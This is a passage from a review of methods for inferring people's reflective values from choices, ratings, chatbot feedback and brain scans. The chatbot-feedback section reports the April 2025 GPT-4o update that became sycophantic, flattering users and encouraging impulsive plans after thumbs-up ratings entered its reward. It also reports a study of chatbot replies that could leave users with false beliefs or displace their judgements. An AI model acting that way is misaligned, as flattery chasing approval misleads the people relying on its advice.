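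Some commitments may be only noise. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered people contracts to exercise more and contracts to exercise less, and some people took both kinds. No single view about exercise explains taking both. These people may have misunderstood the offers, chosen carelessly or wanted to please the researchers.

Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that it is less serious in their experiment. Carrera's team studied a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, whereas the phone users kept their limits for weeks. People who set limits also tended to report more addiction and more desire to cut down, while Carrera's team found no such strong link with other signs of self-control problems.

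The third reason comes from a different test, in which the researchers asked people to predict how much they would earn from the payments for reducing their use, then offered them a choice between the payments and that sum with no conditions. Suppose a woman expects to cut an hour a day and earn $50. If she trusts her self-control, she should take the unconditional $50, which she gets even if she changes her mind. Preferring the conditional payment suggests that she wants the pressure to cut back, and 24% of participants said they valued the conditional payment more for this reason.

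A builder could copy Carrera's method and offer opposite commitments, such as a cap on time in an app and a penalty for leaving too soon. The number of people who accept the penalty, the implausible commitment, gives a rough idea of how many accept the cap for no good reason. Repeating the offer would also help, because someone who accepted carelessly is less likely to keep accepting through a month of reminders.

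The absence of a commitment is much weaker evidence of what a person values. A woman who doesn't foresee her lapses won't commit to preventing them, and participants in the phone experiment slightly underestimated their future use, by about six minutes a day. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that offers of commitment can harm people who foresee only part of the problem. Suppose a woman expects the temptation to spend her savings to be worth $15 to her, and agrees to a $20 penalty for giving in. If the temptation turns out to be worth $25, she spends the savings and pays the penalty. She would appear to have broken two promises, though she may value saving as much as someone who chose a large enough penalty.

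Even a well-informed commitment shows only what a person wanted when she made it. A student who panics after one bad exam might lock every entertainment app for a term. If she asks for access a month later, she may be giving in to temptation, or she may have calmed down.

### Showing people their inconsistencies

When two of a person's choices conflict, a researcher can show her both and ask which one she endorses. Economists have tried this mainly with lotteries, because the standard theory has precise rules, called axioms, about which choices are consistent with each other.

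For example, many people prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. If *U* is the value of each prize and winning nothing is worth 0, the first choice implies that

$$U(30) > 0.8\,U(45)$$

Dividing both sides by four gives

$$0.25\,U(30) > 0.2\,U(45)$$

which contradicts the second choice. The person has broken the independence axiom, under which reducing both chances of winning in the same proportion shouldn't change which lottery she prefers.

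Someone whose choice breaks an axiom of rational choice might consider it a mistake, or she might value certainty and see nothing wrong with it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with payments that gave them a reason to answer honestly. The participants then chose between lotteries. When a choice broke an axiom the person had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let the person reconsider.

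Many participants wanted to follow the axioms and revised their lottery choices to fit them. An earlier draft, *When Choices are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2019), describes these participants as a majority and concludes that most of the violations were mistakes. Another team had 596 Cornell students make hypothetical retirement investment choices and then reconsider them. On average, the revised choices fitted all but one of the axioms better.

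People may move towards the axioms partly because of how researchers present them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) objects that existing methods involve some "education" or "preaching". A participant who learns about a principle of rational choice, and then hears that she has broken it, may revise to avoid looking foolish. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky reported in 1974 that people continued to break such a rule even after reading arguments in its favour. The exception among the Cornell students is mildly reassuring, since students who only wanted to please the researchers would have had no obvious reason to resist one axiom.

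The builder of a preference model could use the same method with less pressure. The builder could show the donut buyer that last week she ordered an apple at noon for 4 p.m., but today she bought a donut at the counter. The builder could then ask whether she would like to change either choice in future or keep both, without suggesting that consistency is better. If she says that she likes apples on busy days and donuts on slow ones, the choices don't conflict. If she disowns the donut, she has given the builder a reason to discount it.

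Her answer would still depend on when she gave it. She may be hungry when she chooses, whereas people revising choices between lotteries in a laboratory don't usually crave one of the options. Asking her at the counter and again the next morning would show whether she has the same second thoughts in a different state, and asking her to rate the food after eating would add evidence about how much she enjoyed it.

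### Fast and slow choices

In a shorter online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that mistakes correlated with response times, so a builder might want to treat quick choices as impulsive and slow ones as considered.

But people also choose quickly when the decision is easy. Adding noise to the earlier timing model of taste and health shows why. If the leaning towards the better option grows by *v* units a second on average, the threshold for acting is *a* and the noise has a standard size of 1, the chance of picking the better option and the average time taken are

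$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The function tanh rises towards 1 as its input grows. With a threshold of 1, a woman who strongly prefers the donut, with *v* at 2, picks it 98% of the time and takes about 0.48 seconds. If she only slightly prefers it, with *v* at 0.2, she picks it 60% of the time and takes 0.99 seconds. She takes longer in the second case because the options are closer in value, not because she is reflecting more deeply.

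Ian Krajbich and colleagues (2015) made this objection to studies that used response times to decide whether people are instinctively selfish or generous. Once they took account of how strongly people preferred one option, neither kind of choice was systematically faster. They could also make selfish choices look faster or slower than generous ones by changing the sums of money at stake.

Response times can help a model measure the strength of a preference. If two people each choose a donut over an apple ten times out of ten, their choices alone don't show whose preference is stronger. But if one always answers at once and the other hesitates, the one who hesitates is probably closer to changing her mind.

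That inference works only if both women are equally careful. When the woman with the slight preference is in a hurry, she might lower her threshold to 0.5. She then chooses in about 0.25 seconds, faster than the woman with the strong preference, and picks the donut only 55% of the time. A builder should therefore compare her response times with her own usual ones in similar circumstances. Even then, a long pause may only mean that she found the muffins appealing too.

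## Ratings and feedback on platforms and chatbots

A video site records what its users watch and may also ask them to rate each video afterwards, and the two records can conflict. Someone might watch cat videos every night but give them two stars, and give five stars to the only documentary she finished all month. A site that relies on her viewing will recommend more cat videos, while one that relies on her ratings will recommend documentaries she may never start. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, show how a builder could combine the two records to learn something they couldn't learn from either one alone.

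### Enrichment and temptation

Anwar and colleagues model each video as having two values for a given viewer. Its *enrichment*, *u*, is what she gets out of watching it, and its *temptation*, *v*, is its immediate appeal. They leave open whether enrichment means long-term benefit, stated preference or something else. The viewer's choices and ratings each depend on both values. Anwar and colleagues assume that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices, because people usually reflect more when they rate a video than when they pick one.

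Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.3 in her choices and 0.8 in her ratings. A video's choice score *C* and rating score *R* are then

$$C = 0.3u + 0.7v, \qquad R = 0.8u + 0.2v$$

| Video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat video | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Documentary | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

The site sees only the two scores, but two equations are enough to solve for two unknowns:

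$$u = 1.4R - 0.4C, \qquad v = 1.6C - 0.6R$$

For the cat video, *u* is 0.476 − 0.276, which gives the correct value of 0.2.

A builder who treated the ratings as a measure of enrichment alone would estimate the cat video's enrichment at 0.34, which is too high, and the documentary's at 0.76, which is too low. The documentary would still rank above the cat video, but other pairs can be ranked in the wrong order. A quiz show with an enrichment of 0.5 and a temptation of 0.9 gets a rating score of 0.58. A gardening programme with an enrichment of 0.6 and a temptation of 0.3 gets 0.54, even though it enriches the viewer more.

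The builder has to know the weights to use the equations, and can't work them out from the scores alone. If ratings were pure, a cat video with an enrichment of 0.34 and a temptation of 0.84 would produce the same two scores. This is a small version of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann proved exists for behaviour in general.

One reliable fact from elsewhere would go a long way. Suppose the builder somehow knows that the cat video's enrichment is 0.2. Its choice score is 0.49 above that and its rating score 0.14 above it, a ratio of 3.5. In this model the ratio is the same for every video, so the builder can find the documentary's enrichment by looking for the value of *u* that satisfies

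$$0.41 - u = 3.5\,(0.76 - u)$$

The answer is 0.9. But the builder still has to decide what counts as a reliable fact about enrichment, which is a normative assumption.

The method also works better when people choose and rate in different frames of mind. With the original weights, an error of 0.05 in a rating score changes the inferred enrichment by 0.07. If enrichment had a weight of only 0.4 in ratings, the same error would change it by 0.35. A rating given the moment a video ends may therefore add very little.

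### Recommending what people will watch

A site can know which videos are enriching and still not know what to recommend. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

Anwar and colleagues therefore include the things a person could do instead of using the site. If *P* is the chance that she accepts a recommendation and *u*<sub>o</sub> is the average enrichment of her alternative, the site should recommend the item with the highest

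$$P\,u + (1-P)\,u_o$$

Suppose the alternative's choice score varies from evening to evening around an average of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Add a popular science programme with an enrichment of 0.6 and a temptation of 0.7, which gives it a choice score of 0.67. The best recommendation depends on what she would otherwise be doing:

| Recommendation | Chance she watches | Expected enrichment if she would otherwise scroll another app (0.1) | Expected enrichment if she would otherwise study (0.8) |
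|---|---|---|---|
| Cat video | 83% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Popular science | 80% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Documentary | 33% | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Nothing | – | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The science programme is the best choice when the alternative is scrolling, because she will probably watch it. When the alternative is studying, the documentary is best, mostly because she will probably turn it down and study.

Extra options can also do harm. If the site shows the cat video next to the science programme, she picks the cat video, which scores 0.69 to the programme's 0.67, and on a scrolling evening her expected enrichment drops from 0.50 to 0.18. In standard models an extra option never hurts, because the person can ignore it.

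Anwar and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated users with 250 items and 100 outside activities. It gave users more enrichment than recommending by clicks, by ratings, by temptation or by enrichment alone. This held even when the method had to estimate most quantities from past choices and ratings, though the researchers still supplied the average enrichment of each user's outside activities. A real site might learn that average from a short survey. When the site's items were better for people than the alternatives, recommending by clicks beat recommending by ratings because it kept people from doing something worse.

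The researchers also used MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings. It doesn't record which films people were offered but didn't choose, so the researchers simulated those choices from the dates of the ratings. They also assumed that the ratings reflected only enrichment, so this test skipped the step of separating enrichment from temptation in ratings. Their method again outperformed the alternatives, but the simulated viewers followed the model the method was built for, and nobody has yet shown that it leaves real viewers better off.

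### Return visits

Many platforms get few ratings, but every platform records when people come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose using these return times. Content that is merely hard to put down might draw a person back within hours, but that effect should fade quickly, while content she found useful should keep bringing her back for longer.

Their model is a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. Seismologists use the same mathematics for aftershocks. A user's rate of visits at time *t* is

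$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[\alpha_1 \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2 \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')}\right]$$

Here μ is her ordinary rate of visits, and the sum runs over her past visits. The first term in the brackets is the impulsive effect of a visit (system 1), and the second is the effect of its usefulness (system 2). For each effect, α is the average number of extra visits it directly triggers, and β is how fast it fades. The impulsive effect fades faster by assumption.

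Suppose an evening of celebrity gossip and a good language lesson each lead to 0.4 extra visits on average. The gossip's effect fades exponentially at a rate of 2 per day, and the lesson's at 0.1 per day. About 86% of the extra visits from the gossip come within a day, compared with 10% of those from the lesson. After a week, the gossip has no noticeable effect, but half of the extra visits from the lesson are still to come. A platform that counted only visits within a day would favour the gossip.

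Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, enough data from this model determines both effects. In simulations, recommending by the estimated usefulness served users much better than recommending by engagement. The model also improves on the scrolling model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a platform can't tell from usage that a user is about to quit. Here, a user's visits gradually become less frequent as she gets less from them.

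The model's weak point is its assumption that lasting effects are useful ones. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addiction, in which people may return regardless of how their last visit went. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that habits can also fade slowly, and the model would count a slow-fading habit as usefulness. It would also undervalue a video that taught someone to fix a dripping tap, because that person would then have no reason to come back.

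### What Twitter users said they wanted

Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies and time spent. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that this favours impulsive behaviour even if nobody intends it to. Fast emotional reactions are more frequent and more alike from person to person than considered judgements, so a system that learns to predict behaviour will predict them best. The system then shows people more of what they react to, which produces more reactions for it to learn from.

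If Lerman is right, people should be lukewarm about what such a system picks for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

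Overall, users liked the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and were more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the other political side (0.24). People felt worse about their political opponents after reading them.

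The comparison with a chronological feed matters because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry tweets under any ranking. Here both sets of tweets reflected the accounts each person already followed, though the ranking may have influenced those choices over the years by suggesting accounts.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

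These answers are stated preferences, which aren't always reflective values. A person clicking through twenty tweets in a paid survey is not making an informed and unhurried judgement. She may want to see fewer opposing views tonight and still believe she ought to hear them, or she may have thought about it and decided she would rather not hear them. Milli and colleagues discuss an earlier Facebook study that found the opposite pattern for race and religion, where ranking by stated preferences showed people less of their own group than ranking by engagement did. People may be more willing to endorse a political bias than a racial one.

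A small change to the third feed greatly reduced hostility to political opponents without showing people more content from their own side. When a person wanted several tweets equally, the researchers broke the tie in favour of those without such hostility. This introduced a value that the researchers chose, but only to break ties.

The study has limits. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the third feed drew on only twenty tweets, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement.

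In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Poruz Khambatta and colleagues compared two recommenders in an experiment with 6,488 people. One targeted what people actually preferred, and the other targeted what they would ideally prefer. People who used the second clicked somewhat less, but they felt better off, were more likely to say their time had been well spent, and were willing to pay more for the service. This is the most direct evidence that asking people about their ideals changes recommendations in a way they welcome, although they may have felt better off after a single session partly because they enjoyed having looked at something worthy.

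### A thumbs-up at the end of a chat

Chatbots ask for feedback too, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

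Adding a second signal can change which answer scores higher, depending on its weight. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings have a quarter of the main signal's weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.925 to 0.825. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.3.

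This appears at first to conflict with Anwar and colleagues' assumption that ratings are more reflective than choices, since a thumbs-up is a rating and it made things worse. One explanation is that flattery is a temptation that affects ratings more than choices, because people enjoy it most once they have read it. Another is that the users lacked information. Someone who asks whether to leave her job and hears that her plan is brilliant can judge how the answer feels, but she won't know for months whether it was good advice.

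Anthropic's researchers found signs of the same problem in conversations with its chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million of them for "disempowerment potential", meaning that the chatbot could leave someone with false beliefs, replace her value judgements with its own, or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average.

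Approval was below average in conversations with signs that the person had already acted on the advice or adopted the judgement, for example by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. However, people who seemed to have taken on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, presumably because they hadn't found out that the beliefs were false. The exact rates are uncertain because a language model classified the conversations and only some users rate them. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect if a rating becomes better evidence only when the person learns how things turned out.

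### Feedback with hindsight

One remedy is to ask for ratings later. Developers can't wait months for each one, so *RLHS* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) simulates the outcome instead. After a conversation, a language model generates a plausible account of what happens next, and the rater uses it to judge the chatbot's answer.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a television feature, and it says that a model without the feature can probably do everything she wants. If she rates the chat immediately, she may rate the answer highly. If she first learns that she bought the television and couldn't find the feature at home, she will rate the answer lower. Liang and colleagues report that people reached their goals more often, and were more satisfied, when they used chatbots trained with this second kind of rating, called hindsight feedback, than when they used chatbots trained in the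 usual way.

The usefulness of simulated hindsight depends on the accuracy of the simulation. A model can reliably predict that a buyer will miss a feature the product lacks, but it is much less reliable at predicting whether a particular woman will be glad in five years that she left her job. Even real hindsight can mislead, because a person may regret sound advice that turned out badly by chance. For example, someone who insures her house for thirty years and never has a fire might rate the advice to buy insurance as poor, even though it was sound.

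In the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues, an executive proposes a related approach, learning from the regrets of similar but older users. This would replace a simulated future with real people's experience. A twenty-year-old could learn a lot from what forty-year-olds wish they had done, but she may not share their values, either now or when she is forty.

### Letting people say what they value

A platform can also let people describe what they want in their own words. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add a person's written request to the usual ranking formula:

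$$\text{score} = \text{engagement score} + w \times \text{fit with the request}$$

A user's request could be "Never recommend me war movies" or a wish to see respectful posts by people they disagree with. A language model judges a large sample of films and requests in advance, and the researchers train a much faster model to imitate its judgements, because asking a language model to check every item against every request would be far too slow for a large platform.

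The researchers tested written requests with 19 users of Letterboxd, a website for rating films. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films with ordinary filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with both the filters and written requests. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the ease of expressing their preferences at 6.2 with requests and 3.2 without, and their satisfaction with the recommendations at 5.7 with requests and 4.9 without. They marked about the same share of films as interesting, 16% with requests and 14% without. The researchers did not check whether anyone watched the films, which was the step that failed in the *Lawrence of Arabia* example.

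A written request may express a passing want rather than a considered one. People can use the same text box to ask for films that will broaden their horizons or for films with a green ogre. The weight *w* determines how much the request counts relative to past behaviour, so it matters whether the platform or the user sets it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could easily let users set it.

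Some values are hard to put into words without help. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), a language model interviews people about examples of an AI agent's behaviour and asks them to criticise it and work out what they care about. A second language model then uses the conversation to score new examples on the person's behalf. In studies with 30 people, its judgements were 9 to 12% more accurate than those of a similar system without the reflective interview.

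That result is encouraging, because the interview helped predict the person's own judgements instead of replacing them with somebody else's. But Lyngs and colleagues warn that the way a system asks strongly influences what users say they want. For example, people will talk more about fairness if an interviewer asks, "Have you thought about fairness?" One check would be to interview the same person twice with differently worded questions and keep only the values that come up both times.

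### What comparing two options leaves out

Most reward models learn from people's choices between two answers. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show that this can fail for a person who has several values, even if she answers every question honestly and carefully.

Some values concern the pattern of many decisions and not any one of them. Suppose a father wants to divide his free evenings equally between two children, Anna and Ben. He also slightly prefers evenings with Anna, because she plays chess. Over two evenings, he gives equality a weight of 0.9 and chess 0.1:

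| Monday | Tuesday | Equality | Share of evenings with chess | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Anna | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Anna | Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Ben | Anna | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Ben | Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A scheduling assistant asks him whether he would rather spend Monday with Anna or with Ben. For the sake of equality, he would prefer Anna if Ben has Tuesday, and Ben if Anna has Tuesday. He doesn't know who will have Tuesday, so these preferences cancel out. Averaged over both cases, Monday with Anna is worth 0.525 and Monday with Ben 0.475, so he chooses Anna because of the chess. He answers the question about Tuesday the same way. The assistant then gives Anna every evening, which is worth 0.10 to him, while splitting the evenings between Anna and Ben would have been worth 0.95.

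Flanigan and Si prove that no amount of this kind of data would reveal how much he cares about equality. His choices are equally consistent with caring only about chess. The assistant could find out by asking him to compare whole weeks or to say how he wants to spend his evenings. Chatbot users may also have values of this sort. A student might want mostly hints and an occasional full solution, yet prefer the full solution each time she compares it with a hint.

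Comparisons can also force a person to give an answer she doesn't have. Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference from conflict. A person is indifferent when neither option matters to her, as when she chooses whether to save an old sandwich or a plastic bag from a runaway trolley. She is conflicted when both options matter a lot, as when she chooses between saving her mother and a thousand strangers. Flanigan and Si reread interviews in which 20 people chose who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed some sign of indecision, such as arguing back and forth, and one said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision".

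What people do when they have to answer anyway affects what a model learns. Flanigan and Si simulated people with five values who chose between candidates for a scarce resource, and varied how they settled the cases where they were undecided:

| How undecided people answer | Average loss from the model's decisions | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their most important value | 1.1% | 17% |
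| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Each loss is a share of the gap in value between the best and worst decisions. The first column gives the average loss over many cases, and the second gives the loss in the single most damaging case. The average losses are small, so a builder who only wants decent decisions most of the time has little to worry about. But the model's estimates of the people's values were substantially wrong, by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error, and it could make bad decisions in unusual cases.

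In simulations, models that used "I can't decide" answers usually learned people's values faster than models trained on forced choices, even when the forced choices came from ideal respondents. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the considerations on each side are nearly balanced, though real people might give one because they are tired. Asking whether people were indifferent or torn made almost no further difference to the speed of learning. The distinction may still be worth recording, because a person who is torn may want to make the decision herself.

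### Do people describe themselves too kindly?

Ratings, requests and interviews all depend on what people say, and people want to look good, both to others and to themselves. Todd Yellin, a Netflix executive, said in 2017 that subscribers would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more often. Netflix replaced star ratings with thumbs up or down that year.

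Suppose a viewer rates documentaries higher than she otherwise would because she wants to sound cultured. In the earlier equations, each 0.1 this adds to a documentary's rating raises its inferred enrichment by 0.14 and lowers its inferred temptation by 0.06. The model's estimates would then suggest that she values documentaries highly and needs help to resist everything else, when she only values being someone who likes documentaries.

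The gap between star ratings and viewing could mean that people flatter themselves when they rate documentaries, or that they value documentaries but are too tired to watch them after work, as in the study of unwatched DVDs. When a viewer does watch one, she should get bored and give up halfway if she was flattering herself, but be glad she saw it if she was only tired. A site could test this by recommending a documentary on a free Sunday afternoon and measuring how much of it she watches.

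People also don't always give the answer that sounds best. The Twitter users in the audit by Milli and colleagues asked for fewer tweets from their political opponents but kept the tweets attacking those opponents. Someone trying to seem open-minded would be unlikely to answer that way. The users were filling in an online form about particular tweets, and both the form and the specific questions may have encouraged candor. It is easier to claim a love of debate in general than to ask for more of a specific tweet that annoys you.

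There is better evidence that people's answers depend on who or what is asking. In 2008, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau surveyed University of Maryland graduates about topics such as poor grades and compared their answers with the university's records. People admitted more, and more accurately, on a web form than to a human interviewer on the telephone. A chatbot that interviews people about their values is software like the form but converses like the interviewer. A developer who plans to rely on such interviews could ask some users the same questions on a plain form and see whether they describe themselves less flatteringly.

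## What brain recordings can add

A brain recording might supply evidence that choices and interviews do not, because people can shade their answers about their values but few can control how their brain responds to a picture of a donut. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, point out that people asked hypothetically what they would buy tend to overstate how much they would pay and lean towards options that look virtuous.

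Most of the relevant experiments use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons. To infer a person's reflective values from such a recording, a builder has to work out what quantity the signal represents (such as the value of a donut), then which process produced the choice (such as planning or craving), and finally whether the person would endorse the result. Most published successes skip these steps and predict choices directly from the signal.

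### Predicting choices from passive viewing

Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011), in *Choice from Non-Choice*, scanned people while they looked at pictures of 20 items, including DVDs, CDs, stationery and lottery tickets. They measured activity in the striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, where earlier scans had found signals that track the value of a reward. Later, outside the scanner, participants chose twice between each pair of items. Levy and colleagues predicted that people would choose whichever item had produced more activity.

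Predictions from brain activity were right about 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For pairs whose items ranked furthest apart in brain activity, they were right 83% of the time. Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Random Utility*, reanalysed the data and found that an item's price and Amazon star rating predicted about 65% of choices. Adding brain activity raised this to about 70%, so the scans contained information that prices and ratings missed. But participants made the same choice both times in about 91% of cases, so a person's first choice would have predicted their second far better than a brain scan.

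Webb and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to measurement error, and the results for lottery tickets show how large it was. Each ticket offered a 50% chance of winning a prize between $10 and $30. Everyone should prefer a larger prize at the same odds, and the participants did. Yet the model predicted that raising the prize above $10 would increase demand by only about 2% when it used prefrontal activity and 5% when it used striatal activity. Correcting for measurement error raised these figures to roughly 10% and 20%, which are still far too low.

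In a harder test, Smith and colleagues showed 27 participants 100 snacks, three times each, without asking them to choose between them. Participants knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one snack, but not that they would have any influence over which one. Afterwards they chose one snack from each of 50 pairs, with no snack in more than one pair. The researchers fitted a model to 48 of a person's choices, used it to predict the other two, and repeated this with different pairs left out. Because each snack appeared in only one pair, the predicted choices were always between snacks that had not been used to fit the model.

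The predictions were right 68% of the time for just over half of the participants and no better than guessing for the rest. Webb and colleagues put the rate for the whole experiment at 61%. Where the method worked, its probabilities were useful. When the model's estimate that someone would choose a snack rose by 10 percentage points, the actual frequency rose by about 8. A builder could use a weak predictor like this if it reliably indicated how uncertain its predictions were.

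The snack experiment did not test whether scans added anything to asking people how much they liked each food. *Neural predictors of purchases* (Knutson, Rick and colleagues, 2007) found that adding brain activity to self-reports improved predictions of what people bought. But participants were deciding whether to buy during the scan, so the recordings may have picked up a decision already under way. *Appearance Matters* (Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues, 2012) used patterns of brain activity to predict choices between packaged foods, with at most 61% accuracy.

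All these researchers checked their predictions against choices. A scanner that perfectly predicted a smoker's next cigarette would pass the same test without revealing anything about her wish to quit.

### Forecasting what a crowd will choose

Brain activity in a few people can sometimes forecast the preferences of a large group better than those people's own choices do. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, used scans of 32 people who were deciding whether to give money to 36 film projects from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They compared the scans with the preferences of 2,956 people online. In another experiment, they used scans of 33 people watching 32 online videos, and asked 992 people online whether they would keep watching each one. The table shows how much of the variation in online popularity the laboratory data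 explained:

| Experiment | Choices in the laboratory | Brain activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film projects | 10% | 25% | 31% |
| Videos | 0.5% | 22% | 23% |

The useful signal came from the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, in the first four seconds after a project or video appeared. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex helped to predict what each scanned person would choose, but not what the crowd would choose. Genevsky and colleagues explain this by dividing the utility of an option *o* for a person *i* into two parts:

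$$U_{io} = V_{ao} + V_{io}$$

Here *V*<sub>ao</sub> is an early emotional response that most people share, and *V*<sub>io</sub> covers considerations specific to one person. Suppose nearly everyone's early response to a film about penguins is +2, but a woman in the scanner is behind on her rent, which counts for −3. She declines to fund the film, even though her early response predicted other people's well.

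Two other results fit this account. Responses in the nucleus accumbens were more alike from person to person than responses in the medial prefrontal cortex. Forecasts from laboratory choices also became less accurate when the online group differed from the scanned group in age, education and similar respects, while forecasts from the nucleus accumbens stayed about as accurate. However, the online participants were only a rough stand-in for a real market, because their preferences correlated only weakly with how the projects and videos had done on the original sites (0.12 and 0.24, respectively).

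This method is promising for a company planning an advertisement, but it is poorly suited to modeling one person's reflective values, because the signal forecasts well by leaving out whatever is particular to the person. The woman's worry about her rent was noise in the forecast, yet it may be what she would cite if asked whether she had chosen well.

### From a signal to a value

A correlation between brain activity and choice doesn't show that the activity represents a value. Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain may not routinely compute values at all. They use "value" to mean a number on a single scale, which would let the brain compare an orange with an hour's rest. They accept that people can work out such numbers when they have to, but think people usually choose in simpler ways. For example, someone looking for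 an apartment might take the cheapest, and consider the neighbourhood only if two rents are the same.

An animal can also learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. Hayden and Niv describe an actor–critic learner with four actions that produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor strengthens actions that turn out better than expected and weakens the others, and it may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes the third action, which earns the maximum of 3 drops. But an observer who read the weights as values would wrongly conclude that the fourth action was worth no more than the first.

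People sometimes choose as this kind of learning predicts. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which option in one pair won money more often, and which option in another pair lost money less often. Suppose the options in the first pair win $1 on 75% and 25% of trials, and those in the second lose $1 on 25% and 75% of trials. The worse option in the first pair is still worth 25 cents on average, while the better option in the second is worth −25 cents. When participants chose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to pick the one that lost money. They seem to have remembered that it was the better option in its pair, rather than what it was worth. A preference model that chained together choices from different settings would infer that these people preferred losing money to winning it.

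Hayden and Niv also raise a problem that better equipment would not solve. Even if neuroscientists found neurons that fired in perfect proportion to value, they could know this only by comparing the firing with values inferred from preferences. But researchers can change what people choose just by drawing their attention to an option, without altering what it is worth. To tell a value neuron from a preference neuron, researchers would need a case in which value and preference differ. They would also need a way to measure value that doesn't depend on preference, which they don't have.

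One reply is that some studies of monkeys have found neurons whose responses to a reward stay fairly stable when the alternatives change, although Hayden and Niv say that most findings show the opposite. Webb and colleagues add that Levy's participants saw the items one at a time over about an hour. Comparing those separate measurements would not have predicted any choices unless they were at least partly on a common scale. Changing the signal and seeing whether choices changed too would give stronger evidence. Sébastien Ballesta, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues did this with monkeys in 2020, and reported that weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex biased choices as if it had raised the value of an offer.

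A decisive experiment would test whether the signal is additive, meaning that neurons respond to two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together as they do to one offer of 0.2 ml. If they did, their activity would be hard to explain as attention or preparation for a movement. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this.

A preference model can usefully summarise someone's choices with a utility function even if nothing in her brain corresponds to that function. The economist Milton Friedman similarly compared people who maximise utility to a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he knew geometry. But Hayden and Niv's argument casts doubt on the idea that a brain scan could correct the utilities a model has inferred from choices, since the brain may not contain more accurate ones.

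### Different analyses and repeated scans

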